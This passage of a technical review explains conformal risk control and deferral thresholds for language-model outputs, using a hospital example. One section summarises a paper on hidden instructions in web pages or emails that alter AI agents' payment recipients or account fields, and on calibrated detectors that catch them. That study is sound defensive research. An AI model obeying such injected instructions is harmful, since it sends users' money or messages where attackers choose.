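The last row works because a joint rate that averages 0.5% can exceed 5% for at most a tenth of calibration sets, but it is stricter than necessary. The exact test requires only nine fewer errors than conformal risk control, and lowers the average joint rate from 5.0% to about 4.1%. The hospital can apply the test to every threshold without a further correction because the joint rate never rises with λ. The chosen threshold can be too lenient only if the number of released errors was also misleadingly low at the stricter threshold where the true rate is exactly 5%, and the test limits the chance of that to 10%.

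The choice of margin also affects how often a threshold can be approved. Kotte compared three methods on 716 combinations of model, dataset and score, at targets below 20%. A threshold passed in 51 combinations with Hoeffding's inequality and in 72 with the empirical Bernstein inequality, whose margin shrinks when the losses vary little. A threshold passed in 80 combinations with the third method, a test that works like a series of bets that the error rate is below the target. A threshold passes this test if the winnings grow large enough.

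### Testing thresholds from strict to lenient

The same binomial test can bound the selective error rate. At a threshold fixed in advance, the probability that a released calibration list is wrong equals the selective error rate, so the hospital counts errors among the m released lists instead of among all n notes. With a 5% target and δ = 10%, passing the test requires at least 45 released lists, even if all of them are correct. The test allows at most one error in 100 released lists and 18 in 500.

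Choosing a threshold is harder for the selective rate than for the joint rate because the selective rate can rise and fall with λ, so a good result at one threshold is no evidence about its neighbours. Testing many thresholds also makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. With 100 thresholds, the Bonferroni correction tests each one at level δ/100, which keeps the chance that any bad threshold passes to at most δ but requires much stronger evidence for each.

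*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids that drawback. The hospital fixes an order for the thresholds before it looks at the calibration labels, usually from strictest to most lenient. It tests each threshold at the full δ, stops at the first failure, and uses the last one that passed. The procedure can select a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This bound holds even if the error rate isn't monotone in the threshold. Learn then Test, a 2021 framework, treats the choice of any setting as a testing problem in this way. The framework requires independent cases from one distribution, not just exchangeable ones.

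The testing order must be well chosen as well as fixed, because one early failure ends the search. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) compared several ways of testing candidate policies for releasing answers, over 300 combinations of redraws and data splits. The Bonferroni correction approved no policy in any of the 300. Two orders based on separate data approved a policy in 23 and 22 of them, so each still approved none in more than 90% of the combinations.

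That work also shows why independence matters. Its data contained 4.74 answers per problem on average, and errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. By the standard formula for clustered samples, these answers carry about 37% as much information as the same number of independent ones. A hospital with several notes per patient could likewise overstate its evidence by treating each note as independent.

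*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) used fixed-sequence testing on language models that act as judges. In one experiment, a judge picked the better of two summaries of the same post from the TL;DR dataset. An error was a disagreement with the majority of human annotators, and the target was at least 90% agreement among the comparisons that the system judged.

The system first tried a small model, Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo and finally GPT-4-turbo. If a model's score was too low, the system passed the comparison to the next model, and it abstained if GPT-4-turbo's score was also too low. To compute the score, Jung and colleagues prompted each model five times with examples of different annotators' choices and averaged the resulting probabilities. They tested each of the three thresholds separately at δ/3. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three models'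 rates, so it can exceed the target only if at least one of them does.

They used 500 calibration comparisons and δ = 10%, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data:

| How the threshold was chosen | Judges | Share of comparisons judged | Runs with at least 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% |
| Confidence of at least 0.9 | GPT-4-turbo | 89.6% | 42.0% |
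| Tuned on the calibration data, without a test | GPT-4-turbo | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Fixed-sequence testing | All three | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The tuned threshold met the target in about half the runs, as expected without a margin. The tested system met it in about 90%, as designed, and judged almost as many comparisons. The tested system also had two extra judges, so these results do not show how much the test alone reduces the number of comparisons judged. On comparisons of chatbot answers, with an 85% target, the tested system met the target in 91.0% of runs and judged 63.2% of cases, while GPT-4-turbo with a tuned threshold met it in 54.4% and judged 60.9%.

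*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) aims for the same kind of guarantee but adds a step before deferral. If the judge is uncertain, it searches the web for evidence, and it flags the case for human review only if it is still uncertain. The experiments excluded the flagged cases, so they don't show how well reviewers would have handled them.

### Limiting false discoveries in a batch

The hospital could also collect a day's notes and decide about all of them together. This is the setting of *Conformal Alignment* (2024), in which Gui, Jin and Ren selected trustworthy outputs in question answering and in the writing of radiology reports. They trained a predictor of output quality on some of the labelled data and used its prediction as the score. For a batch of m new outputs, the procedure is:

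1. For each new output, count the wrong calibration outputs that scored at least as high. Add 1 and divide by n + 1. The result is a *p-value*, which is small when few wrong outputs scored so well.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Release the k outputs with the smallest p-values.

The last two steps are the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for testing many hypotheses at once. It controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of a batch's released outputs that are wrong. The share counts as 0 if the batch has no releases.

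With a batch of one, the rule is the same as conformal risk control with the simple loss, and the false discovery rate is the joint error rate. With a large batch and many releases, the false discovery rate is close to the selective error rate. In between, batches with no releases can lower the false discovery rate because they count as zero. If the hospital releases nothing on 80% of days, and a quarter of the released lists are wrong on the other days, the false discovery rate is 5%. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets and batches, so on any given day the share of released lists that are wrong may exceed the bound.

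Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *COIN*, compared a threshold method for question answering with *Conformal Alignment*. COIN scans thresholds from strict to lenient, using either the exact binomial bound or Hoeffding's bound. The comparison measured power, the share of correct answers that the system kept. On multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, with a 15% target and the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, COIN with the exact bound had a power of 0.85, and *Conformal Alignment*'s power was 0.36 lower.

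The comparison favours COIN more than it should, because Wang and colleagues set the power to zero in every trial whose test error was above the target. A method that controls only the average error will exceed the target in many trials, so it loses much of its score even if it keeps plenty of correct answers. The rule also affects the comparison between COIN's two versions. With another model, Vicuna-13B, and a 25% target, the Hoeffding version had a power of 0.92, 0.13 higher than the exact version. Hoeffding's bound is never tighter than the exact one, so the Hoeffding version can't keep more answers on the same calibration data, and its advantage must come from exceeding the target less often. The scoring rule is reasonable for a hospital that needs the target met every time, but it combines the number of answers kept and the reliability of the guarantee in a single score.

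### Controlling the release rate as well

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) restores a monotone loss by adding a second threshold. The first threshold decides which cases to accept, and the second decides how many candidate answers to include in the prediction set for an accepted case. Adding candidates never increases the loss, so conformal risk control can choose the second threshold using only the accepted cases. For the question about blood thinners, the hospital would release a short list of possible drugs when the score was high and defer otherwise. The method doesn't help with a free-text medication list, because there is no set to enlarge.

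Selection can break exchangeability if the acceptance threshold depends on the calibration cases but not on the new one. Xu and colleagues avoid this by computing the threshold from all n + 1 scores together. This treats every case alike, but the threshold must be recomputed for each new case. They also give a faster version that computes the threshold once, and state that its bound holds with probability 1 − δ over calibration sets.

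The proof of that statement has a gap. It divides a bound on the average over calibration sets by the acceptance rate for one particular calibration set. The average bound need not hold for a particular set, as the Beta distribution shows, so the division doesn't give the stated result. The experiments can't show whether the statement is true, because they report averages over 100 runs. On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with a 10% target, the faster version had an average loss of about 9.6%, but many individual runs could have exceeded 10%.

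A low selective error rate is worth little if the system rarely releases anything. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore bounds three quantities at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selective risk is at most α, the release rate is at least a chosen minimum, and the value of the system is at least a computed amount. The value counts a benefit for each release and subtracts a fixed penalty for each deferral. To bound the selective risk, Yu and Liu average the rearranged loss A(L − α) over the calibration cases, add a margin based on its variance, and accept a setting only if the total is at most 0. They divide δ among all the settings on a fixed grid, so the operator can choose the most valuable setting that passes.

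Yu and Liu's certificate requires a large calibration set: about 2,800 notes before any setting can pass, given 35 candidate settings, a 5% target, δ = 10% and a release rate of 20%. About 560 lists would be released from those notes, and all of them would have to be error-free, whereas one exact binomial test needs 45 error-free lists. Yu and Liu's margins also cover fractional losses, which the binomial test does not. They tested the certificate only on image tasks. It approved settings with higher release rates than a Hoeffding-based method on one segmentation dataset, but had no such advantage on another.

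The open-source Python library MAPIE already supports this kind of joint control. Its example *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention* searches for two thresholds that meet targets for precision on both verdicts and for the abstention rate. The example uses simulated judge scores, so its results don't show how well a real judge would do.

### Why a guarantee for each individual note is impossible

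A doctor might want the chance of an unreviewed error to be at most 5% for *this* note, not just on average over notes. No useful method can guarantee that without assumptions about how errors are distributed.

Suppose a method has such a guarantee for every possible distribution, and consider a note x that it releases with a probability of more than 5% over the draw of the calibration set. Now consider a second distribution that is identical except that the model is always wrong on notes almost exactly like x. If such notes are rare enough, the calibration set will almost certainly contain none of them, so the method releases x about as often under both distributions. Since the list for x is always wrong under the second distribution, the chance of an unreviewed error on x is above 5%, which contradicts the guarantee.

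The method must therefore release each note with probability at most 5%. It would defer at least 95% of notes even if the model never made a mistake, and the hospital could get the same guarantee by releasing 5% of notes at random. The argument assumes that notes are so varied that none is likely to recur, so it doesn't apply to groups large enough to appear many times in the calibration data.

### Guarantees for groups

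An overall target can be met even when the error rate in a small group is high. If a group makes up a fraction p of all notes, an overall joint rate of α allows a joint rate of up to α/p within the group. For example, if notes about children are a tenth of the total, up to half of them could result in an unreviewed error under a 5% target.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in AI agents that send emails or make payments. Each action has several fields, such as a recipient, an account number and a message body. Hidden instructions in a web page or email can change a field against the user's wishes, and a detector scores how strongly these instructions seem to have influenced each field. Recipients, accounts and other targets made up about 12% of fields, so a 1% limit on the overall error rate could allow a rate of about 8% among them. In one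 benchmark, a single threshold with a 10% limit kept the overall rate at 2.9% but let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

The paper's solution is to run conformal risk control separately for each type of field, with its own threshold and target. With a 1% limit on targets, the rate of harmful changes was between 0.0% and 0.3% across six models, compared with up to 21.2% for single-threshold methods. However, the measure of legitimate work that still went through was only 9.4% to 14.9%, compared with as much as 43.0% for single thresholds. These figures are optimistic because the score was computed with access to the attacker's text, which a deployed detector would not have.

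For a 1% target, each group needs at least 99 calibration cases of its own. Rahman and colleagues had between 145 and 531 target fields for each model, but at most 22 fields containing credentials such as passwords. They had to pool the credential fields with other high-risk fields, and so lost the separate guarantee for credentials.

The rate within each group is still a joint rate, with all fields of that type in the denominator. In the benchmarks, attackers had tampered with about 85% to 94% of the target fields. If they tampered with only 1% in deployment, the system could let every change through and still meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues therefore also describe a version that calibrates only on attacked fields, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

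### Guarantees for the worst losses

Two systems with the same average loss can also distribute the harm differently. Suppose the loss is the fraction of entries in a list that are wrong. In one system, every list has 5% of its entries wrong. In another, 5% of the lists are entirely wrong and the rest have no errors. Both have an expected loss of 5%, but over the worst tenth of lists, the average loss is 5% in the first system and 50% in the second.

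Statisticians call this average over the worst cases the *conditional value at risk*. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, showed that conformal risk control can bound it. For the worst tenth, they choose a number t from separate data and replace each loss L with

t + max(L − t, 0) / 0.1

The expected value of this new loss is at least the average over the worst tenth, and equals it for the best choice of t. If the original loss never increases with λ, neither does the new one, so the ordinary procedure applies to it.

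However, the largest possible loss grows, so the hospital needs more calibration notes. For a limit of 20% on the worst tenth and t = 0.1, the bound B rises from 1 to 9.1, and the hospital needs at least 89 notes before it can release anything, compared with four for an ordinary 20% target.

With the simple loss, a tail guarantee adds nothing. If 5% of all notes end in an unreviewed error, those errors make up half of the worst tenth, so limiting the tail average to 20% is the same as limiting the joint rate to 2%. A tail guarantee is useful only when some errors are worse than others. Like the original theorem, the method treats the calibration set as random, so the tail average at the hospital's threshold can still exceed the limit.

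## How many outputs must be deferred to meet a target

A hospital could satisfy every guarantee described so far by deferring every note, but its model would then be of no use. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, call a bound on the error rate "vacuously safe" when a system can meet it by answering almost nothing. The number of notes the hospital must defer depends first on the base risk μ, its expected loss if it released every list. If μ is at or below the target α, it may not need to defer any. If μ is above α, simple arithmetic gives the minimum that any method must defer.

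### The deferral floor

Let L be the loss a list would have if the hospital released it, now anywhere between 0 and 1, and let A again be 1 for a release and 0 for a deferral. The hospital either releases or defers each list, so

μ = E(L · A) + E(L · (1 − A))

No loss is larger than 1, so the second term is at most the share of lists deferred. For the joint rate, the target says that the first term is at most α. Therefore

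share deferred ≥ μ − α

For the selective rate, the average loss among released lists is at most α, so the first term is at most α times the share released. Writing d for the share deferred, μ ≤ α(1 − d) + d, which rearranges to

d ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

Kotte derives the selective floor this way, and the joint floor follows from the same split.

Suppose μ is 24%, α is 10%, and a perfect score ranks every wrong list below every right one. Of 1,000 lists, 240 are wrong. To meet the joint target, the hospital must defer at least 140 of the wrong lists (14% of all lists) and can release the other 100, which are 10% of all lists. But those 100 are 11.6% of the 860 released lists, so the selective target requires more deferrals. To meet it, the hospital must defer at least 156 wrong lists (15.6% of all lists), which leaves 84 wrong lists among the 844 released, just under 10%.

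These floors apply even to a rule with access to the right answers, so neither more calibration notes nor a tighter statistical bound can lower them. To lower them, the hospital needs a better model or a looser target. The floors also limit the share of lists the hospital can promise to release without review. Liu and colleagues study operators who require the system to answer at least a set share of cases. In this example, no deferral rule could release more than 84.4% of the lists and still meet the selective target.

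Kotte measured the base risk of Qwen2.5 models, an open-weight family from 2024, at several sizes. With a 10% target, moving from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters changes the floors as follows:

| Task | Base risk | Joint floor | Selective floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in news text (CoNLL-2003) | 42% → 24% | 32% → 14% | 35.6% → 15.6% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 55% → 27% | 45% → 17% | 50.0% → 18.9% |
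| Search-engine questions (NQ Open) | 84% → 70% | 74% → 60% | 82.2% → 66.7% |
| Science exam questions (MMLU-STEM) | 53% → 28% | 43% → 18% | 47.8% → 20.0% |
| Humanities exam questions (MMLU-Humanities) | 35% → 17% | 25% → 7% | 27.8% → 7.8% |
| Extracting fields into a fixed format (JSON) | 6% → 0% | 0% | 0% |

A hospital can compute its own floor before calibrating, but it has to estimate μ from labelled notes. With 1,000 notes and a 5% chance of error in the estimate, Kotte's correction lowers the selective floor by 4.3 percentage points. A hospital that estimates a floor of 15.6% can therefore conclude only that it must defer at least 11.3% of outputs.

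### Why real systems defer more than the floor

Real scores rank errors imperfectly. If a score is unrelated to correctness, using it is no better than choosing lists at random. With μ at 24% and α at 10%, the hospital could then meet the joint target by releasing 10/24 of its lists, which means deferring 58%, compared with 14% under a perfect score. To meet the selective target, it would have to defer every list, compared with 15.6% under a perfect score. A score that tends to rank wrong lists above right ones is worse than a random choice.

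The number of lists the hospital must defer also depends on how the losses are spread across them. If every list had 24% of its entries wrong, no score could select a subset with a lower average loss, and a 10% selective target would again require the hospital to defer everything. The hospital can reach the floor only when enough of the loss comes from lists that are entirely wrong.

Small samples add a third cost, which depends on the guarantee. For the joint rate on average, conformal risk control gives up at most one calibration error. A high-probability bound on the selective rate needs much more evidence. Suppose that every calibration list above a threshold is correct. With δ = 10%, the number of such lists needed to approve that one threshold is:

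| Test | 5% target | 10% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, in Kotte's version | 600 | 150 | 38 |
| Empirical Bernstein, in Kotte's version | 141 | 71 | 36 |
| Kotte's betting test | 95 | 49 | 26 |
| Exact binomial test | 45 | 22 | 11 |

Testing several thresholds can raise these numbers. Chen and Li calculate that meeting a 10% selective target requires at least 44 error-free answers when the operator splits δ equally among ten thresholds.

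### The main scores and how well they rank errors

Researchers usually measure ranking quality by the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUROC of about 0.5.

*Token probability* scores use the probabilities the model gave to the words, or pieces of words, in its answer. They need no extra generation, but their performance depends heavily on how the probabilities are combined. Chen and Li tested several combinations on mathematics problems. Adding up the negative log-probabilities penalises long answers, and in one setting this gave an AUROC of 0.11, meaning that wrong answers nearly always ranked above right ones. On Omni-MATH with their 8-billion-parameter model, using only the final boxed answer gave 0.63, while averaging over the most surprising tenth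 of the tokens in the written-out answer gave 0.76. Across their experiments, a plain average over all tokens did about as well as that last method.

*Agreement among repeated samples*, or self-consistency, is the share of further samples that match the model's main answer. Each further sample requires one extra generation.

*Semantic entropy* groups the samples by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. It equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. If seven of ten samples name warfarin, two name Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, and one names apixaban, the groups have shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is then 0.33 with natural logarithms, compared with 0 when all ten agree and 2.30 when all ten differ. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that token-level entropy rises when a model merely has several ways to phrase a correct answer. Grouping by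 meaning avoids this problem.

*Stated confidence* is a number the model writes when asked how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) notes that it works with any model, whereas providers of commercial frontier models often withhold token probabilities. A related score, *P(True)*, is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, reinforcement learning can make stated confidence less well calibrated. A calibrated threshold uses only the order of the scores, so this would not hurt it unless the scores also bunch together near the top and no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

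Kotte compared the first three kinds of score on eight datasets, averaging over models:

| Score | Finding names (3 datasets) | Answering questions (2) | Exam questions (2) | JSON extraction (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 0.52–0.54 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.82 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.51–0.54 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.49–0.54 | 0.79 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.65–0.72 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.73 |
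| Semantic entropy | 0.50–0.53 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.68 |

Agreement was the best general-purpose score, and the token scores were close to guessing on everything except question answering and JSON extraction. The semantic entropy result is weak evidence about the method because Kotte grouped samples by exact wording, which would put warfarin and its brand name, Coumadin, in different groups. Combining the scores with a fitted formula raised the AUROC by only 0.004 on average, and never allowed a threshold to be approved in a setting where each score had failed on its own.

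*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 graduate-level science questions with GPT-4.1 mini. All three correlated weakly with correctness (0.31, 0.21 and 0.19), and with so few questions the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

### Errors that the model repeats with confidence

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, all the samples agree, the semantic entropy is zero, and both scores are at their best possible value. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often other scores miss such errors as well. They called an error *self-consistent* if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. For four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions, they then tested how well each score separated correct answers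 from each kind of error:

| Score | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled answers to predict errors from a model's internal state. It held up best, but commercial providers rarely give access to that state.

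Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer varying errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A larger model therefore has a lower deferral floor, but a larger share of its remaining errors is self-consistent. Sampling cannot reveal these errors, so the gap between the floor and the actual deferral rate may widen.

Ding's main experiment used 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. So about 37% of all cases were wrong despite high agreement, and any joint target below that would require a threshold above 80%. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed with each other less often and were slightly more accurate. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When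 Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though this test used only 48 questions.

A smaller check on newer models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate was 20%. Ding could not control the sampling temperature for these models. Some GPQA questions also seem to have wrong answer keys, which makes confident errors look more common than they are.

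A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Ding found more overlap between GPT-4.1 and a Claude model, which chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of the questions that both got wrong. These findings are compatible because Ding counted only questions that both models had failed, and only three wrong options were available. But agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

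### How often a threshold could be approved

Kotte ran the largest test of how often a guarantee is achievable. The test used six open-weight models (four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 72 billion parameters, Gemma 3 at 4 billion and Ministral at 8 billion), eight datasets, up to six scores, and targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, for a total of 716 configurations. Kotte's version of conformal risk control bounds the selective rate, here with 90% confidence. Kotte used 60% of each dataset for calibration and 40% for testing.

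| | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations with an approved threshold | 51 (7.1%) | 72 (10.1%) | 80 (11.2%) |
| Of these, among the 88 where losses varied little | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Of these, among the other 628 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Approved thresholds that exceeded the target in testing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average deferral where all three approved a threshold | 7.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |

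Nearly all the approvals came from easy settings, especially JSON extraction, where the models rarely made mistakes. Hard tasks needed looser targets. At a 40% target, the best of the three bounds yielded an approved threshold for 28% of the name-finding configurations, 13% of the question-answering ones and 19% of the exam ones. The 72-billion-parameter model had a base risk of 24% on news text. It had an approved threshold at a 25% target and deferred nothing at 30%. Its minimum deferral rate at a 10% target is only 15.6%, but Kotte tested it only with token-probability scores, which were barely better than guessing on that dataset.

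Kotte attributes the low counts to the floor, but the search procedure must also have lowered them. The search started at the strictest threshold that released at least 20 calibration outputs and stopped at the first failure. With only 20 outputs, all three tests fail at every target up to 20%, even with no errors. A configuration could pass only if many outputs had nearly the same top score, so that the first threshold released enough of them. The number of outputs above a threshold depends only on the scores, so Kotte could have started at 150 outputs and kept the guarantee. The counts therefore understate how often a guarantee is achievable.

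Kotte also tuned thresholds for a 10% target without any guarantee. On average, these thresholds deferred 85% to 87% of outputs and left an error rate of about 2% among the rest, far below the target, but the error rate still exceeded 10% in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. The thresholds approved by the guaranteed method deferred only 7.5% of outputs on average, but that average excludes every setting in which no threshold passed, so it does not show that the guaranteed method defers less.

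### The cost of unnecessary deferrals

A deferral is worthwhile if the expected harm it avoids exceeds the cost of the review. If a wrong list does 20 times as much harm as a review costs, the hospital should defer every list with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Kotte recommends using this cost ratio (5% here) as the target for the selective rate. That target is too lenient because the ratio is the right limit for the riskiest list the hospital releases, so the average error rate among released lists should be lower.

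In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) counted unnecessary deferrals. Şenol's method prompts a model to list the information needed to answer a question, rate its confidence in each item, and answer only if the average rating reaches a threshold. Şenol fixed the thresholds in advance, without a conformal guarantee, and tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions.

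With a threshold of 0.90, the models deferred 12.3% of questions on average and answered 8.9% of all questions wrongly, down from 13.1% when they had to reason step by step and always answer. They had got only 31.3% of the deferred questions wrong in that baseline, so more than two thirds of the deferrals withheld an answer that would probably have been right. This is still much better than random deferral, which would have caught an error 13.1% of the time. A score that identified errors perfectly could have made the same improvement by deferring 4.2% of questions, about a third as many.

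The operator also had little control over the trade-off. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 increased deferrals only from 5.4% to 6.2%, because most confidence ratings were above 0.80.

Two recent commercial models on the panel each deferred about four questions for every error avoided. GPT-5.5 left 8.1% of questions unanswered to reduce its wrong answers from 10.5% to 8.7% of all questions, and Claude 5 Sonnet left 8.2% unanswered to go from 10.8% to 8.7%. These figures may understate how well the newer models perform. Mistral 7B, a far smaller model, had almost the same baseline accuracy as GPT-5.5, about 89%, which suggests that many of the remaining "errors" are flaws in the benchmark.

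Chen and Li's experiments show the cost under an actual conformal guarantee. Their system generates one answer per problem and takes the score from that answer's own token probabilities, so it avoids the expense of repeated sampling. With a 6.5% joint target and a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the results depended on the base risk:

| Model and problems | Right, without deferral | Wrong, without deferral | Right, with deferral | Wrong, with deferral |
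|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, DAPO | 47.9% | 5.0% | 47.9% | 5.0% |
| 8B model, DAPO | 41.4% | 18.9% | 33.9% | 7.1% |
| 8B model, Omni-MATH | 29.3% | 30.3% | 16.7% | 5.8% |

The percentages are shares of all problems, and the system submitted no answer in the remaining cases. In the first row, the base risk was already below the target, so the system released every answer. In the last row, the system withheld wrong answers to 24.5% of all problems and correct answers to 12.6%, for a total of 37.1%. The 7.1% in the middle row is above the target, which is allowed because the guarantee applies to the average.

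Training a model to be cautious was a worse way to reduce errors than calibrating a threshold alone. Chen and Li penalised wrong answers while training the 8B model. Before any threshold was applied, this cut wrong answers on DAPO from 18.9% to 10.2% of problems, but it also cut correct answers from 41.4% to 29.4%. When they then calibrated a threshold for each version at the same 6.5% target, correct answers exceeded wrong ones by 26.8 percentage points for the model trained only to be right and by 19.6 for the penalised one.

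## Errors in the labels and in the human review

The guarantee and the deferral rates above assume that the calibration labels are correct, so that the measured loss equals the real harm, and that the reviewer is always right, so that a deferred case has a loss of 0. Both assumptions fail to some degree in practice, and either failure can push the true error rate above the target even when deployment cases are exchangeable with calibration cases.

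### How a match function decides which answers are wrong

A clinician can check each list by hand when there are a few hundred notes, but when there are thousands, researchers usually automate the check with a *match function*. It takes the question, the model's answer and a reference answer, and returns 1 if the model's answer is as good as the reference and 0 otherwise. A released answer's loss is one minus this value.

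Many match functions count shared words. *Recall* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and *precision* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. The *F1 score* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the reference is "warfarin, metformin" and the model writes a 20-word sentence that correctly names both drugs. Recall is 100% but precision is 10%, so F1 is 18%. With a cutoff of 25%, this correct answer would be labeled wrong.

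Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked three match functions by hand on 100 pairs of answers and references from each of their datasets. The third function prompted the language model to rate the similarity of the two texts from 1 to 10.

| Match function | Mistakes on TriviaQA (short answers) | Mistakes on Temporal Sequences (many long answers) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of at least 0.25 | 0 | 45 |
| Recall of at least 0.5 | 0 | 13 |
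| Similarity rating by the model | 2 | 4 |

Most of F1's 45 mistakes were probably correct answers marked as wrong, because long answers have low precision. Such mistakes are safe, but they send more answers to human review than necessary. If a match function rejected 30% of correct lists at every score, the hospital could release at most about a sixth of its lists under a 5% target, even if the model never made an error.

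### Errors that the match function misses

The guarantee fails when the match function accepts wrong lists as correct, because conformal risk control limits only the errors that the function detects. Suppose it detects 60% of wrong lists, regardless of their score. With a 5% target, detected errors average 5% of all notes, so the true error rate is 5/0.6, or 8.3%, however many calibration notes are used.

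Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a correction. Let C be the number of wrong answers, L2 the number of answers that the match function rejects, and L1 the number of wrong answers that it accepts. Every wrong answer is either rejected or accepted, so

C ≤ L1 + L2

L1 never rises as the match function becomes stricter, so conformal risk control can limit L1 too. To do this, the operator checks n pairs by hand and picks the most lenient similarity cutoff at which (L1 + 1)/(n + 1) is at most a chosen allowance.

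On Temporal Sequences, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a similarity rating of 7 as the cutoff, which produced four mistakes in 100 pairs. The allowance is therefore 5/101, or about 5 percentage points. At the 5% target, the expected match count had a measured error rate of 3.5%, so the true rate could have been as high as 8.5%. On TriviaQA, where recall made no mistakes, the allowance is 1 percentage point.

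A hospital that wants a true rate of at most 5% can allow for missed errors in advance. It could check 200 separate lists by hand and choose a cutoff that misses at most one error, since 2/201 is just under 1%. It would then calibrate λ to a target of 4%. This is somewhat too cautious, because a missed error does harm only if the hospital releases the list.

### When annotators disagree

A manual check assumes there is a right answer and the checker knows it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 model-drafted notes that found six omissions. But when six physicians each wrote notes for those six cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item as the model, so it is debatable whether the model's omissions were errors.

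*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a task with no objective answer: judging which of two replies in a conversation is better. Language models made the judgments and deferred to a person when unsure. Three members of the research team created the labels by comparing 1,800 pairs of replies independently, then discussing each disagreement until they agreed on a label. The bound therefore covers disagreement with a negotiated consensus, and an individual reviewer might disagree with the system more often. The results also exclude pairs that the annotators called a tie, although a deployed judge would receive such pairs too, with no label to identify them.

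The target was to keep wrong verdicts to at most 10% of pairs. The best single judge decided 81.5% of pairs from emotional-support conversations, but only 34.6% of pairs from social chat. Cheng and colleagues also queried the same model three times, with different prompts and random seeds, and took a majority vote. This raised the shares to 97.3% and 49.5%, with errors still within the target.

Combining three models was harder because their scores had different scales. Cheng and colleagues first calibrated a threshold for each model separately and then let the models vote. The vote was wrong on 11.8% to 15.4% of pairs, depending on the dataset, because nobody had calibrated the vote itself. They then multiplied all three thresholds by a common factor, which they chose by applying conformal risk control to the vote's errors. This brought the errors back under 10%, but about 54% of the social-chat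 pairs went to a person.

The proof assumes that the ratios between the three thresholds are fixed, but the algorithm computes them from the same calibration pairs. A strict guarantee would need separate pairs for the ratios, though the effect is probably small. A larger problem is that the loss function assigns no loss to deferral. People probably disagree most on the deferred pairs, so a single reviewer's verdict may often differ from the consensus.

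### The loss of the whole system

To include the reviewer, let H be the loss that remains after a person has handled a case. As before, L is the loss if the hospital releases the model's list, and A is 1 for a release and 0 for a deferral. The loss of the whole system is

A · L + (1 − A) · H

Conformal risk control bounds only the first term. When λ rises past a case's score, the loss on that case changes from L to H. If the model's list was right and the clinician deletes a drug by mistake, the loss rises from 0 to 1 even though the threshold is more cautious. At the highest threshold, the expected loss is the reviewers' error rate on all notes, which may be above α. Fallible reviewers can therefore violate two assumptions of the theorem behind conformal risk control: that the loss never rises with λ, and that the safest setting always meets the target.

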